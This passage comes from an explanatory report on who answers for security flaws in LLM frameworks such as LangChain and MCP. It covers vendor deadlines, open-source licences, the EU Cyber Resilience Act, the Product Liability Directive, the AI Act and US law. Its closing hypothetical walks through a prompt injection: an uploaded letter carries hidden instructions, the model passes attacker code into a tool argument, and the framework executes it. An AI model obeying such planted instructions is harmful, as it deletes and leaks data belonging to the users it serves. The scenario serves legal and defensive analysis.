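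Customers must control who can use their accounts, replace their keys periodically and secure the machines that run LangChain's software. They must also keep prohibited data, such as payment card details, off the platform. If the shop used LangSmith to monitor its refund agent, it would have to remove any card numbers from the data it sent.

LangChain says its repair deadlines are part of service level agreements, which are contracts that set standards for a service. A customer may therefore have a remedy if LangChain misses a deadline, depending on the contract's terms. LangChain's security guidance for its open-source packages has no such deadlines. It offers developers advice and a place to report flaws, but the reporting programme excludes many of the disputed cases.

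LangChain can also patch its hosted servers itself, whereas a fix for the free framework protects a team only once that team installs it. But the deadlines apply only to "confirmed" flaws in the platform, so LangChain and a customer could still disagree about whether a flaw exists. Customers also remain responsible for the agents they build, so the shop would still be responsible for the refund limit.

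### Do developers follow the advice?

The NSA writes that many MCP implementations have no authentication, and that many keep minimal logs or none. It doesn't say how many implementations it examined or what share had these faults.

The coalition describes individual failures. A flaw in Asana's AI features in May 2025 let data cross between organisations and affected up to 1,000 enterprises, and a vulnerable WordPress plugin affected more than 100,000 sites. These cases show that mistakes in widely used products can affect many people, but not how often developers make them, because incident reports only cover failures. The joint guidance has no figures on compliance either.

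Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and Amazon Web Services cite OWASP's earlier guidance on agents or build it into their products, and that GoDaddy has implemented one of OWASP's proposals. Large companies with security teams are the most likely to do this, so these examples are little evidence of whether a small team building its first agent does the same.

Liu and colleagues' 2023 tests of live applications came closer to measuring developers' behaviour, but the applications weren't a random sample, and the tests predate all of this guidance.

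A better study would take a random sample of public projects built on one framework and check whether tools that spend money or delete data require approval. If most developers had left Microsoft's default unchanged for these tools, that would be a strong reason for Microsoft to change the default instead of adding more advice.

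## Who is liable in law, 2024 to December 2026

The security guidance from governments and industry groups is voluntary, though a court might use it as evidence of what a careful developer would have done. Licences, EU product rules and ordinary liability law determine who pays for a breach.

### What an open-source licence can exclude

LangChain's maintainers publish the framework under the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that provides the software "as is", without warranty, and excludes the authors' liability for claims or damages. A company that loses money through a LangChain flaw has accepted these terms by using the code, and has usually paid nothing for it, so it would struggle to recover its losses from the maintainers.

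The disclaimer is weaker against everyone else. The company's customers never accepted the licence, so it generally can't take away their rights. Many legal systems also don't let a contract exclude liability for deliberate harm or gross negligence, which is carelessness far worse than an ordinary mistake. The Apache License 2.0, another common licence, makes an exception for liability that the law requires, such as liability for deliberate and grossly negligent acts. No licence can release a maintainer from duties to a regulator.

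Anyone who sells support makes a second contract with the customer, who can rely on its terms, such as a deadline for repairs, even though the licence contains no promises. The Apache licence allows people to sell support or a warranty for someone else's code, but only on their own behalf, so their promises don't bind the volunteers who wrote the code.

### Application developers under the Cyber Resilience Act

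The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (CRA, 2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software supplied commercially in the EU. Most of them apply from 11 December 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers that break the main requirements face fines of up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The CRA leaves compensation for victims to other laws.

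Whether the EU Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) covers an LLM application depends partly on where the application runs. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of guidance that the Commission adopted in July, users must receive the software and operate it on their side for the CRA to apply. The CRA usually does not cover software that people only reach remotely, so the shop's email agent would be outside it. But it does cover a remote service if an installed product needs that service to work and the manufacturer developed it. The same agent could therefore be covered if it ran behind the shop's phone app, even though the attack would be identical.

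A developer whose product is covered by the CRA counts as its manufacturer and must exercise due diligence when choosing components, including free ones. The CRA suggests checking whether a component gets regular security updates, looking for it in vulnerability databases, or running extra tests. Checking should match the risk, so a tool that runs shell commands needs more checking than a tool that formats dates. A database search would have helped little with GmailToolkit, because its CVE record names no package or version.

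A manufacturer that finds a flaw in a component must report it to whoever maintains the component and also deal with it in its own product. If the manufacturer writes a fix, it must share the code or documentation with the maintainer. A developer who reports a flaw to LangChain and learns that LangChain considers it expected behaviour must therefore still protect the product, even while disputing LangChain's view.

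These duties last for the product's support period, which is at least five years unless people are likely to stop using the product sooner. A manufacturer that builds on langchain-experimental, which LangChain has archived, would have to maintain the risky parts itself throughout that period. Orrick notes that the manufacturer is responsible for the product that contains the component, but not for the component's own compliance with the CRA.

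### When a framework maintainer is a manufacturer too

A maintainer has the same duties if the framework counts as a commercial product. Under the Commission's guidance, whoever publishes the software and controls its development and releases is responsible for it. People who only contribute code aren't responsible, and a site such as GitHub doesn't become a supplier just by hosting the software. Whether the framework counts as commercial then depends mainly on how the maintainer makes money.

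| How the framework is published | Position under the CRA |
|---|---|
| An individual gives it away | Outside the CRA |
| A company or foundation gives it away and sells optional support separately | Not a manufacturer, but may be an open-source steward |
| A company sells one edition and gives away a nearly identical one | Manufacturer of the paid edition, and may be steward of the free one |
| The framework is free, but people buy other services through it | Manufacturer |

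The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2026), for example, does not treat a free command-line tool as a commercial product if its publisher offers training separately. It does treat a free VPN (a service that routes internet traffic through another server) as one if users can pay for more servers through it.

LangChain is somewhere between these examples. Its framework is free, and developers can use it without paying for the hosted LangSmith service, which makes it look more like the command-line tool. A regulator who saw the framework mainly as a way to sell LangSmith could compare it to the VPN. The CRA's introductory text treats an intention to monetise other services through a free platform as a sign of commercial activity. The comparison to the command-line tool seems better as long as the framework works fully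 without LangSmith, but the guidance isn't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point.

If LangChain were a manufacturer, its bounty scope rules would matter much less. It would have to assess risks from the framework's "reasonably foreseeable use" as well as its intended purpose, and supply the framework with a secure default configuration. LangChain can decline to pay a bounty for a flaw that appears only after a developer sets a flag, but a market regulator could still ask how many developers set that flag and whether LangChain had planned for it.

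An open-source steward is a legal person, such as a foundation or company, that gives sustained support to free software meant for commercial use and plays a main role in keeping it going. Stewards must adopt a documented security policy, cooperate with regulators and report some attacks. They are exempt from the CRA's fines. The Linux Foundation, which hosts MCP, is probably a steward. If so, the CRA would require it to have a policy for handling reports like OX Security's, but not to make the change to the SDKs that OX wanted.

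The CRA also allows the Commission to set up voluntary programmes for checking the security of open-source software. A company that depends on a framework could pay for the check. This would help volunteer projects, whose maintainers have neither the money for an audit nor a legal duty to get one.

### Reporting attacks since September 2026

One part of the CRA is already in force. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report two kinds of event: vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents affecting a product's security. ENISA's *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026), a factsheet from the EU's cybersecurity agency, sets out the timetable:

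- an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the event
- a fuller notification with an initial assessment within 72 hours
- a final report within 14 days of a fix or other corrective measure becoming available, or for a severe incident, within a month of the 72-hour notification

Reports go through a single online platform to the national incident response team and ENISA. The duty also covers products on the market before December 2027, so an old application built on an old framework isn't exempt (Jones Day, 2026). Stewards must report exploited vulnerabilities to the extent that they take part in developing the software.

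A researcher's demonstration, such as Porat's attack on LangGraph, doesn't on its own trigger the duty to report an exploited vulnerability, because no malicious actor has used the flaw. The attacks that exploited Langflow's missing login would have triggered it if a manufacturer had learned of them after September 2026.

The manufacturer must report any exploited vulnerability in its product, whoever wrote the code. An application developer therefore can't delay the early warning until the framework's maintainers accept the blame. EU law also provides that a notification doesn't in itself increase the sender's liability, which removes one reason to stay silent.

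### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

The EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules on compensation. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary of the law, *Liability for defective products*. EU countries have until that date to write it into national law. The old rules still apply to earlier products.

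The injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This is close to the expectation test used for LangChain and Langflow, but it protects anyone who suffers the damage, not just the developer. A court can also presume a defect if the product breaches mandatory safety requirements, so failing to meet the CRA's requirements could make a manufacturer easier to sue.

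Software is a product under the directive "irrespective of the mode of its supply or usage", according to the introductory text reproduced by Lexaris. This includes software used through the cloud, so the shop's web-based agent can be a product for compensation purposes even if it is outside the CRA.

The same text excludes "the mere source code of software", which it treats as information. Python frameworks usually reach developers as source code, so a maintainer might try to use this as a defence. The defence would be weak for a package that people install and run, but stronger for a code listing in a tutorial.

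#### Free frameworks and component makers

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial. The IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, notes that requiring personal data in exchange can too. If a company builds a free, non-commercial framework into a product it sells, the company, not the framework's maintainers, is liable for damage caused by the framework's defects.

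The maker of a commercial component can be liable alongside the maker of the finished product if the component was defective and made the product defective. The component maker has a defence if the fault lies in the finished product's design or in instructions from that product's manufacturer. LangChain and Anthropic made this argument about user-written code and STDIO, but in court the component maker would have to prove it.

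When both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies then divide the cost under national law. However, a manufacturer can't recover its costs from a small company that supplied a software component if the manufacturer waived that right by contract. It isn't clear whether accepting a standard open-source disclaimer would count as such a waiver.

Neither company can use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person. If the product was defective, an attacker's involvement doesn't reduce that liability either.

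#### Who can claim, and for what

Only natural persons can claim, according to the articles reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495*. A company that loses business after an attack must rely on its contracts or national law.

The directive also covers only certain types of damage. These are death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used only for work; and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for work. The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses or breaches of privacy by themselves.

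That last limit excludes stolen data, the most common result of attacks on LLM frameworks. If the shop's agent sends one customer's address to another, the person whose address leaked cannot claim compensation under the directive. They would have to use the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows claims for distress as well as financial loss, but only against organisations that decide how to use the data or handle it for someone else. A maintainer whose code runs on the shop's server normally does neither.

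### Article 25 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act has its own rule about suppliers, but it covers only high-risk systems, such as recruitment software that scores CVs. The shop's support agent probably isn't high-risk.

Article 25(4) of the Act (text at activeMind.legal) requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies its tools, services or components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The article doesn't require the supplier to accept any share of the damages.

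Suppliers that publish tools or components under a free and open-source licence are exempt from the requirement for an agreement, unless they are supplying a general-purpose AI model. LangChain would therefore not need an agreement with a recruitment company for its free framework, although it might need one for a paid service built into the same product. *Recital 89* of the EU AI Act instead encourages open-source developers to provide good documentation, such as data sheets for datasets.

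This exemption is easy to defend for volunteers, who can't negotiate with every company that downloads their code. It is less convincing for a well-funded framework company, because the recruitment company may need to know exactly how the framework checks a tool call, and the maintainer knows that best. But the code is public, so the recruitment company can at least read it.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, a business takes over the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The original provider still has to cooperate. For example, someone who turned a general document assistant into a CV scorer couldn't hand the duties back to the assistant's maker.

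Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them as part of its Digital Omnibus package, until December 2027 at the latest for systems such as recruitment software.

### How US law might divide the fault

The United States has no general federal law like the CRA or the Product Liability Directive. Most claims would fall under state contract, negligence or product liability law.

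Contract law favours the maintainer. Under the commercial code that nearly all states have adopted, a seller can usually disclaim implied warranties with words such as "as is". Courts may not even treat a free download as a sale. A company that pays for support has a better claim, but its contract will probably cap the damages.

Contractual limits on liability don't always block a lawsuit. In May 2025 a Georgia judge allowed Delta Air Lines to pursue a gross negligence claim against CrowdStrike, whose faulty security update had grounded many of the airline's flights the previous July. The judge did not find CrowdStrike liable, but the ruling suggests that a vendor that skips basic testing can't count on its contract to end the case early.

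To win in negligence, the claimant has to show that the maintainer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the harm. Earlier reports about the same component would help show that the harm was foreseeable. A CVE that names the framework could also help, but it wouldn't bind the court. Most states let a jury divide fault by percentage, which suits a breach that either the maintainer or the application developer could have prevented. The main obstacle is that many courts won't award negligence damages for purely financial losses between parties without a contract.

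Product liability has the same difficulty with financial losses, and US courts have disagreed about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed against Character Technologies, a chatbot company, so far as they concerned defects in its app. That case was about a teenager's death, which is much closer to the injuries product liability was made for than to a data leak.

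The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of US law, has rules for component suppliers that closely resemble the framework dispute. A supplier is liable if the component itself was defective and caused the harm. If the component was sound, the supplier is liable only if it took a substantial part in integrating the component into the finished product and the integration caused the defect. LangChain's serialization flaw would fall under the first rule. A shell tool that a developer exposed to the public would fall under the second, and LangChain would probably not be liable, because publishing a general tutorial is very different from helping to design one customer's product.

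#### Equifax and the Struts framework

The best-known US enforcement case over a framework flaw is older than LLM frameworks. In 2017 attackers stole the personal data of about 147 million people from the credit reporting company Equifax. They got in through a flaw in Apache Struts, a free framework for Java web applications. The Apache Software Foundation had published a fix in March, about two months before the theft began, but Equifax hadn't installed it everywhere.

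Although the flaw was in the framework, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and other authorities pursued Equifax, which agreed in 2019 to pay at least $575 million. The FTC cited the case in January 2022 when it warned companies to fix a flaw in Log4j, a free Java logging library, or risk legal action.

Both examples involve companies that had a patch available, so they are weak evidence about a flaw that a maintainer refuses to fix. They do show that a US regulator is likely to start with the company holding the data, which made promises to consumers and can pay a settlement. The volunteers behind a free framework usually made no such promises and can't pay a settlement.

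### One breach with two kinds of maintainer

Suppose that in 2028 a company sells a phone app for storing family photos and documents. An AI agent on the company's server sorts the files, using a free framework. The framework's maintainers promise in its documentation that it treats tool-call arguments as data, but because of a bug, its parser runs some of them as code. The company has also made a mistake by giving the agent access to every customer's files at once.

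An attacker opens an account and uploads a letter containing hidden instructions. The model puts the attacker's code in a tool argument, and the framework runs it. The code deletes thousands of customers' photos and copies their tax documents. One customer, a wedding photographer, loses pictures taken for clients.

#### If volunteers run the framework

The volunteers are individuals who charge nothing, so they are outside both the CRA and the Product Liability Directive. The app company is liable for the deleted family photos even though it didn't write the faulty parser. If it restores them quickly from a backup, customers may have little or no loss to claim for. Customers whose tax documents the attacker copied would claim against the company under the GDPR. The photographer can't claim under the directive for work files and has to rely on the contract with the company.

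The company must also send an early warning within 24 hours of learning about the attack, tell the volunteers about the flaw in the parser, and fix it in its own product. It must share any fix it writes with the volunteers, but the CRA doesn't require them to release it. The company could try suing them for negligence under national law, but it accepted their disclaimer and they probably couldn't pay.

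The company earned money from the product, chose the framework and could have limited the damage by giving the agent access to only one customer's files at a time. These are reasons for it to bear nearly all the cost, though that may seem unfair because the volunteers made the mistake that let the attacker in.

#### If a company sells services around the framework

Now suppose a business publishes the same framework for free and sells optional support, which the app company never bought. Under the Commission's guidance, the business isn't a manufacturer, but it is probably a steward. Because it develops the framework, it would have to report the exploited flaw. It would also have to follow its own policy for handling vulnerabilities.

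Whether the business would owe compensation is less certain. The March draft limited the Commission's guidance to the CRA, so a court could still decide that the business supplied its framework commercially under the Product Liability Directive. The business would then be liable for the deleted photos together with the app company. It could blame the finished product's design, citing the agent's excessive permissions, but this defence should fail because the permissions didn't cause the parser to run code. The permissions would matter later, when the two companies divided the compensation between them.

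If the app company had bought a paid edition, the framework business would clearly be a manufacturer under the CRA and a component maker under the directive. It would owe security fixes for that edition throughout the support period. Users of the free edition would probably benefit too, since the code is nearly the same.

The answer changes if the parser works properly and the attacker instead uses a shell tool that the app company switched on. If the documentation clearly warned that the tool needed a container and the app company ran it without one, the framework business could argue that its component wasn't defective, or that the fault was in the app's design, and either argument should succeed.

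In the United States, the app company would still be the obvious target for regulators and customers. Customers could also sue the framework business over the faulty parser, and a jury might assign it part of the fault. The customers would first have to persuade the court that lost photos and stolen tax documents are more than financial losses, and that would be easier to argue for the photos.
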